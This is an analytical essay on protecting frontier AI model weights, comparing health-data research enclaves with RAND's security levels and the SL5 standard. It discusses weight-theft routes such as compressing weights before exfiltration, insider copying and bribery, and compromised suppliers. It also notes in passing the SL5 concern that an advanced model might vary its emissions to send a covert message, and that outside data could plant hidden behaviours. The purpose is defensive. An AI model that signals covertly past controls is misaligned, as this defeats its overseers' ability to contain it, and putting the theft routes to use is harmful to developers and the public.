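The epidemiologist with the blood-pressure study loses almost nothing when staff remove the patients' names, since the study depends on drugs, dates and kidney tests. A thief who gets the same table will find it much harder to blackmail anyone in it. This is the main idea behind "safe data" in the Five Safes. It works because the details that make records useful for research are mostly separate from the details that identify the patients.

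Separating names from records is imperfect, as *The Guardian* showed when it found one UK Biobank volunteer's records. But it reduces the harm from every other failure, because even if the airlock, the contracts and the login system all fail at once, the thief gets a table without names.

Nobody can scramble model weights enough to make them worthless to a thief and still leave an interpretability researcher anything worth studying. The researcher wants to know how the model reasons, plans or writes code, and the thief wants those same abilities.

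One partial substitute is for researchers to debug their code on a weaker stand-in model. But a finding about a weak model may not hold for a strong one, and safety researchers often care most about abilities that only the strongest models have.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is probably the closest equivalent to removing names from patient records and works to some extent. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* reports that the developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out data on certain viruses, and that both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. However, some of the same researchers then restored part of Evo 2's missing ability by training it further on viruses that infect humans. Leaving out one subject also leaves the model's other abilities in place, so a state that wanted a model for AI research would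 have little reason to care if it did poorly on virus tasks. Safety testers, however, could not use that model to measure the danger that the missing data would have created.

RAND suggests giving people less direct access. Most uses of a model don't require unrestricted read access to its weights, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that makes them difficult to copy. This is a sensible way to make the setting safer, but the file remains as valuable as before.

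Under the Five Safes framework, model weights have almost no "safe data" protection, so the other four controls (safe people, projects, settings and outputs) have to compensate. If all four fail, the thief gets a fully working model.

### How long would the copying take?

Their size, however, makes weights harder to steal than patient records. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models take up terabytes and would keep growing. A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, and the time a thief needs to copy it is that number divided by the connection speed in bits per second. The table compares this time with the time needed to copy a 50-megabyte file of health data, which can hold about 100 characters on each of 500,000 people.

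| Speed of the connection | 2-terabyte model | 50-megabyte health table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | Under half a second |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 40 seconds |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 67 minutes |

At the slowest of these speeds, about twice that of an old dial-up modem, copying the model would be almost pointless, but a thief could still take the health table in an hour or two.

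An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave in a given time, uses this difference. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have taken more than that, however clever the attack. Text also compresses better than weights, so a developer can set a tight limit and still send customers their answers.

A health enclave can't rely on limits on output size in the same way. One line about one person may be harmful, so any limit loose enough to let useful results out would also let some harmful records out. Someone therefore has to read the outgoing files. Large collections of genomes and scans are an exception. They can take up more space than a frontier model, so a thief who wanted a whole collection would have the same problem as a thief of weights.

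A partial copy of a model's weights is also worth much less than a partial copy of patient records. The SingHealth attackers could have got what they wanted about the prime minister from a tiny part of the database, but a tenth of a model's weights would not give a thief a tenth of its capability. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than all of it. They did not test this assumption, but it is reasonable. The main exception is a rival developer, who might learn something about the model's design from even a fragment.

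This gives people who guard weights more room for error. If an output checker at a health enclave wrongly releases a one-megabyte file, it could expose thousands of patients. A file of that size would hold one two-millionth of the 2-terabyte model. If each of the roughly 5,000 files released in OpenSAFELY's pilot had been a megabyte of stolen weights, together they would have held about 0.25% of the model.

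Slow copying also gives the defender more time to notice. Brown and colleagues model this as a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance were 1%, a thief would have about an 83% chance of finishing an 18.5-day copy unnoticed and practically no chance of finishing a 5-year one. The 1% is illustrative and may be too high for some defenders, given how long SingHealth's attackers went unnoticed.

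The times in the table are for copying the full file. Brown and colleagues found that thieves could shrink the weights first, enough to cut the copying time from months to days. They mainly tested models much smaller than frontier ones, but a developer should still assume that a thief needs to move much less than the full 2 terabytes.

The size of model weights makes them harder to steal only if the thief has to send them over a network. Brown and colleagues exclude an insider who could copy the weights to a USB drive, and a 2-terabyte drive is small enough to carry out in a pocket.

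### Who gets hurt, and can anyone undo it?

When someone steals patient records, the patients are the main victims. They might face embarrassment, discrimination or blackmail, and researchers may lose the trust of future volunteers. But the custodian knows who could be affected, so UK Biobank, for example, could write to its volunteers. In Britain, a regulator can also investigate on their behalf.

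A developer whose weights are stolen loses part of its lead and perhaps some customers. But the worst harm could fall on people with no connection to the company, if someone removed the model's safeguards and used it for cyber-attacks or to help build a weapon. Nobody can draw up a list of these people or warn them. RAND was concerned that one security team's idiosyncratic judgement could therefore have consequences far beyond its own company. A developer that based its security spending only on its own potential losses would probably spend too little.

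Neither kind of theft can be undone. A bank can replace a stolen card number, but a patient can't get a new medical history. Meta could not recall LLaMA from BitTorrent, and a developer that improves its next model still can't disable the stolen one.

The owner may at least be able to trace a copy, as UK Biobank did with some of the Xianyu listings. Brown and colleagues tested hiding marks in model weights to show where a stolen copy came from, and found that the method required few resources and was reasonably robust. Such marks might deter an employee who fears prosecution, but they can't undo a theft. They are also useless until the owner sees the copy, and a state could keep a stolen model on its own servers indefinitely.

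A state that stole model weights would have a good reason to keep them to itself, because sharing them would give away its advantage. The people selling health data on Xianyu wanted as many buyers as they could get. A state's theft of weights might therefore lead to fewer copies than a petty criminal's theft of health data.

### Weights age faster than genomes

A model loses much of its value when better ones appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $200 million in computing would cost about $25 million to match after two years and just over $1 million after five, even if computing itself got no cheaper. A thief who took five years to copy the original at 100 kilobits per second would therefore get a model that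 others could by then match for just over $1 million.

Model weights lose value as they go out of date, which makes them a worse investment for a thief than a simple valuation suggests. But a state that used a stolen model to speed up its own AI research might get most of the benefit in the first few months and keep the results after the model was out of date. Some dangers also fade more slowly. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon this year could still do so in ten years, unless defences had improved.

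Some health data loses its value to a thief sooner than other data. An address soon goes out of date, and an old prescription may interest nobody. A genome stays the same for life and also reveals something about the person's parents and children, so the American rule on sensitive data sets a much lower threshold for genomes than for other health data. Records without names can become riskier over time, as other leaks and public sources give an intruder more details to match.

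A thief also needs more equipment to use stolen weights than stolen patient records. Almost anyone can open a table of diagnoses on a laptop. RAND thought that someone who stole a model would need its architecture, which they might be able to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. In 2024 RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), so a single answer is cheap. But the thief first needs specialised chips with enough memory to hold the model, and a state that wanted thousands of copies working on AI research would need a large data centre.

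A hobbyist who stole a frontier model might not be able to do much with it except publish or sell it. States and large companies are the thieves best placed to use the weights, and also the most capable of stealing them. But the weakest attackers can use stolen health data almost as easily as the strongest.

### Ideas are easier to steal than weights

A rival can get much of what it wants without taking any weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared weights with "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how developers use to build better models. These insights have no natural "size defense", because some of the most important can be explained in a few sentences. The experts at their workshop thought even an idea like the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

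A thief with the weights has a working model immediately, while a thief with an idea still has to train one, which takes data, engineers and a great deal of computing power. But the idea can be used again in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Anyone who had stolen it before its publication could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

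For a well-equipped state, ideas might well be a better target than weights. Stealing them is more likely to succeed, copying them takes almost no time, and their value may last longer, although some ideas go out of date within weeks or occur to rivals independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company could reasonably protect its weights and its ideas at different levels, for instance level 4 for one and level 2 for the other, but a state facing that arrangement would presumably start with the ideas.

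An enclave for outside researchers does little about this, as it does little about distillation. It could even make the problem worse, because people who study the weights closely may learn how the developer built the model. RAND noted that an engineer can memorise a model's architecture and leave with it. Health enclaves have always had the same weakness on a smaller scale. An analyst who recognises a neighbour in the records can remember the diagnosis, which output checkers cannot prevent.

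### Hazardous pathogen data as a case in between

Some biological data look like health records but are dangerous for reasons closer to those that make weights dangerous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts data into five levels by what an AI model could learn from them. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and is unrestricted. The next two cover general patterns in viruses and diseases that could cause pandemics in animals. The top two cover what makes viruses dangerous to people, and researchers would have to use those data inside a TRE.

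The danger here doesn't come from anyone's identity, so removing names wouldn't reduce it. The researchers do propose a partial version of safe data, in which a TRE would hold only the variables a project needs and, where possible, summaries calculated from genetic sequences instead of the sequences themselves. This could work well for some projects, but in others scientists need to study the hazardous details themselves, and weights present the same difficulty.

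The proposal would also protect weights, because researchers who trained a model on highly hazardous data inside the TRE could not take its weights out. Dundee's health enclave checks models for memorised patient data before releasing them. The proposed restriction instead addresses what a model can do, which is much closer to a frontier developer's concern.

Size gives these data little protection, however. The genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 has about 30,000 letters and would fit in an email. Stolen data of this kind are no easier to recover than health records or weights, which is one reason the proposal focuses on new data that nobody has yet put online.

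The suggested precautions appear designed to stop departing employees, people using hijacked accounts and people who download in bulk. Operators would look for a user who downloads suspicious amounts a week before leaving a job, or an account that suddenly connects from an unexpected country. They would limit how much each user could take and plant decoy data that honest researchers would have little reason to open. The list includes facial recognition for the most hazardous level. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers, also objected in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) to data being posted where "no one can track who downloads it".

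This group is more hostile than the careless colleagues Ritchie and Welpton had in mind, because some approved users might want to cause a pandemic. But the proposal does not name states as possible thieves. Other countries appear in it mainly as partners that would need to adopt similar rules.

That omission is easier to defend for pathogen data than for weights. The researchers stress that such data take money and expertise to produce, so controlling access could be a real obstacle for a small group without a laboratory. A state with good virology laboratories could produce much of the data itself, so it would have less reason to steal them. The same argument doesn't work for frontier models, since a state may want to steal one precisely because it can't train anything as good.

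## Which enclave controls hold against insiders, intruders and states?

Nobody can make model weights less valuable by removing names, so an enclave that holds them depends on its other controls. Imagine a developer that copies an ordinary health enclave, puts a frontier model inside and lets in outside researchers who want to study how the model works. Four kinds of people could cause the weights to leave:

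- a careless analyst, who breaks a rule to save time
- a malicious insider, who has legitimate access and acts alone
- an intruder, who has stolen an approved researcher's login
- a state, which can recruit the insider, equip the intruder and attack the enclave directly.

### Vetting and training

Vetting relies on an applicant's past predicting their future conduct, and on the applicant doing the work themselves. UK Biobank's checks were fairly thorough on paper. Institutions needed a track record of legitimate health research and had to operate from a country not under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff checked each researcher's background and ran the names through sanctions-checking software. The charity also discussed some categories of applicant with government bodies, including the National Protective Security Authority.

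Vetting should stop an impostor with an invented employer. It is much weaker against a scientist with a real post who has agreed to help an intelligence service, because everything in that person's record is true. Vetting also happens only when someone applies, and a person who was honest then may accept a bribe three years later.

Training mostly helps careless analysts, who may not realise that a file contains anything sensitive. It does little to stop an insider who intends to steal. Intruders bypass both vetting and training, but teaching researchers to recognise fake login pages makes their credentials harder to steal.

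A weight enclave would have the advantage of admitting far fewer people. UK Biobank had more than 28,000 researchers to write to when it closed its platform, whereas a developer might admit 50. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 works for a foreign service and vetting catches 80% of them. About six agents would get through among 28,000 applicants, while the chance of even one getting through among 50 would be about 1%. These rates are invented, and a state would try harder to get someone into the smaller group. But a developer could give 50 people long interviews and require security clearance.

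### Contracts and bans

Contracts deter people who have something to lose, such as researchers who need the data for their next paper. Under its contract, UK Biobank forbids researchers from selling the data or passing it on, and can audit whether they have deleted their copies.

A ban on the whole institution extends this incentive to colleagues and managers, but it can be awkward to apply. UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya Hospital after the Xianyu listings, but the hospital is part of Central South University, which had its own approved projects. UK Biobank said it would seek assurances from the university that the hospital was meeting its obligations.

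A rich enough attacker can overcome deterrence by offering an insider a large enough bribe. If a researcher values their career at $1 million and sees a 10% chance of losing it by getting caught, their expected loss is $100,000. A criminal offering $20,000 is unlikely to persuade them. A state running an OC4 operation on $10 million could offer $1 million and have most of its budget left.

The intelligence officer making that offer has signed no contract and is probably beyond the reach of the courts. A ban from future projects would not deter an agency that needs to copy the weights only once. Enforcing a contract also requires someone to discover the theft first.

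Some of the checks that accompany contracts also assume that people are honest and have research careers. UK Biobank made institutions confirm every year that everyone with access was properly registered, which works only if the institution knows and tells the truth. Its staff also compared the names on published papers with the list of registered researchers, which could expose an unregistered colleague who helped with an article but would miss a thief who published nothing.

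### Identity checks

SATRE tells operators to be "reasonably convinced" of who each user is, give each account to only one person and require a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. These controls depend on account holders wanting to keep other people out. If they do, an intruder with only a stolen password should be unable to log in, so the second proof is worth requiring.

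A researcher who wants to help a colleague log in can read out the code from a second login check as easily as the password. UK Biobank's platform gained such a check after its provider reported suspicious activity, but the oversight committee did not say whether the check was in place when unregistered people used their colleagues' accounts. A malicious insider also passes the check, because they are logging in as themselves.

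States can attack the login service itself. SATRE lets operators use an outside company's login service, and Arenas and colleagues recommend a proven service over a home-made one. This is sensible, as home-made login systems tend to be worse, but a state that took over the service could log in as any researcher.

Restricting where people can log in from would help more. SATRE makes this optional, but Tier 3 of the Turing Institute's scheme keeps researchers in controlled offices and allows no remote access to the office network. Under that rule, an intruder with a stolen login would have to get into an office or take over a computer already there. This would inconvenience researchers who live far away, but it would be manageable with 50 users and several partner universities that had suitable rooms.

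### Work without downloads

Enclaves stop people downloading data mainly because researchers make copies for convenience and then lose track of them. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* attributes UK Biobank's GitHub leaks to such copies. UK Biobank's oversight committee wrote that "the issue resolves itself" if the data stay on the platform.

This works just as well for weights. However, an intruder with a researcher's login can still do whatever the researcher could do inside the enclave, and so can a malicious insider.

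Photographing the screen is a greater risk to health data than to model weights. One photograph may reveal a patient's diagnosis, but a screen might show 5,000 characters of a model's weights, and a 2-terabyte model would fill at least 400 million such screens. Automatic screen recording is faster than photography, and Arenas and colleagues thought no remote connection could prevent it completely, but the thief would still need to record for a very long time.

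A state that has broken into the server can copy files without using the enclave's download function. Arenas and colleagues limit the damage from break-ins by building an isolated environment for each project and deleting its data when the project ends. With patient records, this stops someone who breaks into one project from reaching another project's data. It would do less for weights, because several projects may need the same model, and if each environment had its own copy, a thief would have more places to steal it from.

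### Reviewed jobs instead of interactive access

Under code-to-data access, the researcher's program can read the weights but the researcher can't. If a reviewer also reads the program before it runs, a malicious insider has to show the reviewer the code meant to steal the weights. An intruder has to do the same through someone else's account, then wait for a reply that may go to the real account holder. A careless analyst can't leave a copy of the weights somewhere unsuitable. These are considerable improvements on a virtual desktop, but SATRE lists code-to-data access only as an option.

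*Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, by Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, points out that most enclave users have no reason to disguise a patient's record as a statistic in their results, because they can already see the record. Users who submit code without seeing the data do have a reason, at least in theory. The paper considers the practical risk small, because the code would have to do something odd that served no honest purpose, and any check would reveal it.

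Review is more reassuring for ordinary statistics than for weights. Code for legitimate interpretability research may read large parts of a model, alter them and save long lists of numbers, so reviewers can't treat any of these actions as a warning sign. They would need to understand the research well enough to tell an unusual experiment from a theft. Few people may be able to do this, and many of them will know the applicants.

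The Turing Institute's scheme uses informal review. Researchers work on remote desktops, and "referees" review the software that researchers bring in and the files they take out. The referees are volunteers, usually from the same institution, and count as independent if they have no immediate interest in the project's results. A programme manager can do the review if no referee is available. Such review is a reasonable way for colleagues to catch each other's mistakes, but a state could try to recruit or deceive a referee just as it could a researcher.

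### Everyone and everything one job depends on

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a model can detect when it is being tested. The researcher submits a job that runs the model on 10,000 prompts, records its internal activity and returns a graph. Even if the researcher never sees the weights, their secrecy depends on everyone and everything in this table.

| Step | People the developer must trust | Components the developer must trust |
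|---|---|---|
| The researcher writes the code | The researcher, in case the review misses something | The researcher's computer |
| The researcher submits the job | Staff who approve projects and create accounts | The login service and the job system |
| A reviewer approves the code | The reviewer | The review system and any outside software the code uses |
| The job runs on the weights | System administrators, and a cloud company's staff if it owns the machines | The operating system, chips, internal network and encryption keys |
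| The machines stay in their building | Guards, cleaners and repair engineers | Locks, alarms, cables and replacement parts |
| A checker releases the graph | The output checker | The airlock |
| The system records the job | Anyone who can change or delete the logs | The logging software and the place that stores the logs |

Code-to-data access stops researchers from viewing the weights directly and makes the security of their computers less important. It leaves the administrators, suppliers, hardware and building as exposed as before, and it adds a job system and a reviewer.

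The job system needs particular care. Arenas and colleagues warn that a similar web application, used to manage projects, might be able to alter all the protected data and change who has access if it is badly built. They recommend giving the application no powers of its own, so that it can do only what the logged-in user could already do. They also recommend separate accounts for building the infrastructure and for running the systems inside it. This limits what an intruder gains from one stolen account, but someone still has to hold the accounts with the most power.

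The researcher's code will probably use software packages that strangers wrote, and attackers have occasionally got malicious code into official package collections. At Tier 3, Arenas and colleagues allow only approved packages, and suggest choosing them by factors such as how many people use and maintain them and how often they are updated. Popularity helps to rule out an amateur's trap, but it is poor evidence that a state hasn't tampered with a package, because tampering with a popular one would get the state into more places. The designers considered the risk low because the enclave has no internet connection through which malicious software could send data. However, results and repair engineers still leave the enclave, and either could carry data out.

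Encryption protects weights from someone who steals a disk, as long as the thief doesn't have the key. SATRE requires operators to encrypt stored data but lets a cloud provider hold the keys, and it only recommends encrypting data that move between parts of the enclave. A state with an agent at the cloud company might therefore get both the encrypted weights and the key. Chips also have to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so the hardware needs to be secure however good the encryption is.

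Suppliers would be hard to avoid. UK Biobank runs its platform on an American company's software and cloud servers in Britain. SATRE requires operators to check that suppliers meet their security requirements and to monitor whether they keep to their contracts. These checks help against a careless supplier, but they give little protection if a state has secretly broken into a supplier that believes it is keeping to its contract.

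### Output checking

Output checkers look for results that could identify a patient. Ritchie and colleagues explain that checkers sort statistics into types that hardly ever identify anyone, such as regression results, and types that might, such as tables of counts. The safer types get only light checks, which leaves more time for riskier outputs, such as a table showing one accountant in Cornwall with a rare disease.

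Part of a health dataset is dangerous mainly if it reveals something about a person, so a health enclave's output checker looks for personal information. A list of numbers copied from a model contains none and would pass. To protect weights, a checker would instead have to judge how much of the model a file reveals, whatever the file appears to be about.

Nobody can reliably check a model file for hidden data by eye. Ritchie and colleagues found that manual checking already fails for trained models in health enclaves, because a model may contain millions of numbers. They thought staff could spot simple attempts to hide data in a document or spreadsheet but had no clear way to check a model file. Checkers had been able to more or less ignore the risk because hiding data seemed to bring so little reward, but they no longer thought this was true for machine learning. According to HDR UK's *How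 to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, the vast majority of Britain's secure data environments still rely on manual output checks.

Checkers can't ban every file that reveals something about the weights, because every useful finding about a model does. Results that are harmless separately might together let someone reconstruct part of the model, and a checker who sees one file at a time would miss this.

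Output checking would catch a careless analyst who tried to export a conspicuously large file, but it would not reliably catch an insider or intruder who had prepared for the check. A state could also recruit the checker. OpenSAFELY's rule that two checkers must agree makes this harder, though both would need to know what to look for.

Limiting the size of exports may work better than checks that require someone to understand each file. UK Biobank planned a temporary size limit on exported files, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. Such a limit suits weights better than patient records, but it would have to apply to a project's total exports as well as to each file.

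Ritchie and colleagues say that blunt controls have worked well in TREs because they free staff to examine the difficult cases. They also note that researchers rarely need to export a trained model, so a TRE could examine each one in detail. The Turing Institute's referees get both the file and the script that produced it. Having the script would help with weights too, because a reviewer may learn more from how a list of numbers was produced than from the numbers.

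### Logs and audit

Logs are useful if they are complete and somebody reads them in time. SATRE requires operators to record general usage, such as the number of users and projects, but only recommends recording who opened which dataset and when. An operator that ignored the recommendation could have trouble working out what an intruder had seen.

UK Biobank was still reviewing archived logs weeks after it learned of the Xianyu listings. A late review can help after a leak of patient records, because the custodian can trace the leak, warn people and fix the weakness that allowed it. It can also help an AI developer identify a thief, but only after the thief has the model.

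Logs mainly help staff find and correct a careless analyst's mistakes. They may also deter a malicious insider who knows that staff read them. An intruder appears in the logs under someone else's name, so staff would have to notice that the account was behaving strangely. A state can wait for months while behaving normally, and if it controls an administrator, it may be able to delete the evidence.

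Code-to-data access makes logs much more useful, because the operator can keep a copy of every program that ran. If someone discovers a new kind of theft in 2028, the developer can search the jobs from 2026 for signs of it.

### The controls compared

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements, of how well each control would protect model weights if a developer copied it from a good health enclave. Each rating covers one control on its own.

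| Control | What it assumes | Careless analyst | Malicious insider | Intruder with a stolen login | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and training | A good record predicts good behaviour | Moderate | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Contracts and bans | Users have a career to lose | Moderate | Moderate | Very weak | Very weak |
| Identity checks | People guard their accounts | Weak | Very weak | Strong | Weak |
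| Work without downloads | People copy files for convenience | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Reviewed jobs | Reviewers can recognise harmful code | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Output checking | A checker can see the harm in a file | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Very weak |
| Logs and audit | Someone reads complete logs in time | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |

### Why an imperfect enclave may be worth having

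One reason to build an enclave despite the weaknesses in the last column is that most known failures belong in the other columns. Careless researchers put UK Biobank's data on GitHub, and LLaMA leaked after Meta decided to send out the file. An enclave that stopped only accidents and opportunists would have prevented much of this.

An enclave would also reduce the number of people who can copy the weights. If a developer sent a model to 50 universities and five people at each could reach the file, a thief could approach any of 250 people, spread across 50 computer systems of varying quality. With an enclave, the thief might be limited to a dozen administrators. Those administrators would be tempting targets, but a developer can watch 12 people much more closely than 250.

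Weak controls can still make theft harder. An insider who has to get past a reviewer, a size limit and an output checker needs more skill and time than one who can copy a file to a USB drive. Many people who would copy the file would not try to get past those controls. Each attempt also leaves a record that the developer would not have if the weights were on a university's server.

An enclave may be easier to defend than the developer's main product. RAND notes that commercial models are hard to isolate because customers expect them to be available online. Researchers can usually wait a day for results, so the developer can disconnect the research system from the internet, inspect its traffic slowly or turn it off for a week if something looks wrong.

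Convenience also matters. Arenas and colleagues felt morally responsible for breaches by researchers who avoided the secure facility and worked somewhere less secure. If researchers are willing to use a developer's enclave, the developer could likewise avoid pressure to send them copies of the weights.

### Why it could disappoint or do harm

A capable thief will look for the cheapest way to steal the weights. Suppose it would cost $200,000 to steal them through an outside researcher who has a copy and $1 million through an employee. If an enclave raises the cost of the researcher's route to $5 million, the cheapest theft rises only to $1 million, because the thief can bribe the employee instead. Raising the cost of the researcher's route above $1 million gives no further protection against this thief until the developer also makes its employees harder to recruit.

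The calculation looks worse for a developer that previously gave outsiders no access. If stealing the model through an employee costs $1 million, adding an enclave that a thief could defeat for $500,000 halves the cost of theft. Whether an enclave improves security therefore depends on whether it replaces a less secure form of access or adds a new way to reach the weights.

Some thieves can't change routes, however. A dishonest doctoral student with an enclave account probably doesn't know an administrator to bribe. The displacement argument therefore applies more strongly to states and professional gangs, which can try several approaches at once, than to opportunists.

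Several weak controls may also protect less than they appear to. If three independent controls each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all of them. But suppose one administrator can turn off all three, and a state has a 5% chance of recruiting that person. The state's chance of success is about 5%, 50 times what it would be if the controls were independent. The same problem could arise if all three controls depend on the same job system, cloud provider or login service.

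Critics of health data platforms also worry about false assurance. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that participants and the NHS had been told from 2006 to 2021 that UK Biobank would share only anonymised data. Rocher said *The Guardian* had shown this year that the assurance did not hold.

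After the Xianyu case, the oversight committee also wrote that once output checking was in place, such an incident "should no longer be possible". Competent checkers may well catch a plain table of patient data disguised as a result, but a developer could easily misread the committee's statement as evidence that output checking stops thieves in general.

A developer might take more risks because its enclave resembles a respected one. If the enclave cuts the risk from each outside researcher to a fifth, but the developer admits ten times as many researchers, the total risk from them doubles. The developer could also give researchers access to a more dangerous model than it would otherwise have shared, or spend less on protecting the copies that serve its customers.

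### What evidence would help decide

Evidence from health research supports using enclaves to prevent careless leaks, but there is much less evidence that they stop thieves. Ritchie and colleagues found no evidence that TRE users had maliciously hidden data in their outputs, but until recently those users had little reason to do so. UK Biobank's new output checks may provide a useful comparison once they have run for a few years. If leaks of newly supplied data nearly stop, that would confirm that the checks help prevent accidents and simple theft.

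A developer could test the rest itself by putting a worthless file the size of a frontier model in the enclave and hiring skilled attackers to steal it. Some would start with a researcher's login, some with an administrator's, and others would try to get in through a supplier. The case for partial protection would be stronger if the attackers needed much more time and money than they did against the previous arrangement, and if staff noticed them before they had copied much. If most of them succeeded through the administrator's login or a supplier with about the same time and money as before, the sceptics would be right that the enclave displaces attacks to other routes.

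An enclave could pass every technical test and still encourage bad decisions by giving false assurance, so that risk needs a separate test. Developers would have to publish how many people could reach the weights before and after the enclave opened, which models outsiders could study, and whether spending on other defences had fallen. A developer that showed that fewer people had access and that it had not cut spending on other defences would have a good answer to the sceptics.

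## What would a research enclave built against states require?

A developer that copies a health enclave gets controls meant for honest researchers and then has to strengthen them. The SL5 Task Force instead started with a top-priority state operation to steal a model and worked out what kind of facility could protect it.

The result is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a partial draft published as version 0.1 in March 2026. It mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and adds them to American government security rules that a developer would also have to follow. The SL5 Task Force (2026) revised the text in June but kept the version number. The standard is designed for a developer's internal work, so outside researchers would need a further arrangement.

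### A network with no outside connection

The outer part of the design is the SL5 network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can cover several sites, such as two data centres and an office in San Francisco, with encrypted links between them.

The weight enclaves sit inside the wider network and hold "covered models", the ones a developer has decided need this level of protection. Training, fine-tuning, inference (running a model to get answers) and interpretability work on covered models all take place in the enclaves, because they need direct access to the weights. All other work stays in the wider network.

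Each weight enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. This should stop an intruder in one enclave from moving directly to another. Staff who need to send out more data than the egress limit allows must carry it on encrypted drives. These rules would be awkward for a developer that trains one model across several data centres, since the sites normally exchange huge amounts of data during training. The Task Force accepts that such training may prove infeasible. Its only suggestion, which it calls speculative, is to exchange updates by drive once a day.

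### What each control is for

Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in a weight enclave. The signature lets a machine confirm that a program is exactly the one the reviewers approved, so an intruder can't simply bring in a copying tool. The standard also bans interactive coding there. In an interactive session, a researcher writes each line after seeing the result of the last, so nobody can test the code in advance.

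Hardware limits how fast data can leave. The Task Force wanted a physical limit because it would still work if a thief had taken over the software undetected. The standard gives no figure because the right one depends on the size of the model. At 100 kilobits per second, a 2-terabyte model would take five years to copy, but everyone using the enclave would have to share about a gigabyte of outgoing data a day. If ten enclaves held the same model, a thief who had broken into all of them could copy a tenth from each and finish in six months. The limit also doesn't protect the encrypted drives, so security also depends heavily on who carries them and who holds the keys.

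Sensitive operations on weights need two people's approval, and at least one of them must be a custodian from the most thoroughly vetted group. The developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 people can give approval and a state has a 5% chance of recruiting each of them. The state has a 46% chance of recruiting at least one, but only a 12% chance of recruiting at least two. With 50 people, the chance of recruiting at least two rises to 72%. Two recruits would still have to be on duty together, which a developer can make less likely by rotating the pairs.

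Vetting comes in five grades, because deep checks are slow and intrusive. Everyone fills in a form modelled on the questionnaire for American security clearances. People in the top two grades are also interviewed, as are their referees. From the third grade up, staff have to report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. In the fourth they also give notice of travel, and in the fifth they also accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The developer repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest grade and every 13 months for the highest.

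The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The protected areas, called Red Zones, normally have no windows, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admit only the person who has identified themselves. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. The walls must block radio waves so that eavesdroppers can't pick up signals leaking from the equipment. The racks that process covered models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The Task Force also considered that an advanced model might vary these emissions on purpose to send a message.

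A host computer normally controls AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run the models. The standard assumes that an attacker may control the host. Each accelerator therefore has to block the host from accessing its memory, run only signed software, encrypt what it sends to other accelerators and resist physical tampering. The weights would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator could decrypt them.

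All these protections fail if someone tampered with the chip at the factory. Developers have to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, inspect critical hardware with techniques such as X-rays, and pass their security requirements down to their suppliers' suppliers. Each link between sites needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

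Outside data is also treated as a possible attack, since it might contain examples meant to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. It is held in a separate area for screening. The Task Force admits that no known screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

### How RAND's levels build up to this

RAND's 2024 benchmarks show how much of this a developer would need against weaker attackers. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

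| | SL3: criminal gangs and insiders | SL4: ordinary state operations | SL5: top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Through software that makes copying harder | Through specialised hardware | On a completely isolated network |
| Limits on output | A cap on queries from one account | Hardware limits on the output rate | Rules that stop approved staff taking out large amounts of data |
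| Staff | Monitoring for insider threats | Occasional integrity tests | Supervised access for everyone |
| Hardware | Separate devices for weights | Chips that keep weights encrypted in memory | Mathematical proof that key components work as designed |
| Suppliers | About as secure as the developer | Only approved software | In-house or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

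The last row gives a sense of the attackers RAND had in mind. If a state had an even chance of getting past any one layer, it would get through two independent layers 25% of the time and eight about 0.4% of the time. Eight independent layers would be very hard to build, though, because layers tend to share administrators and suppliers.

A developer can have some of the right measures without reaching the security level needed, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it limited outgoing data and required two people to authorise access.

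RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. The debate about output limits was heated. Supporters thought the limits were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while opponents thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The SL5 Standard firmly favors output limits.

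### Which parts would a health researcher recognise?

Someone who had used OpenSAFELY would find the basic routine of a weight enclave familiar. The table compares the main controls with their closest equivalents in health enclaves.

| Weight enclave | Nearest equivalent in a health enclave |
|---|---|
| Signed code runs where the weights are | Code-to-data access |
| Hardware limits outgoing data | Output checking, which examines content instead of volume |
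| Two people approve operations on weights | Two checkers approve each file in OpenSAFELY |
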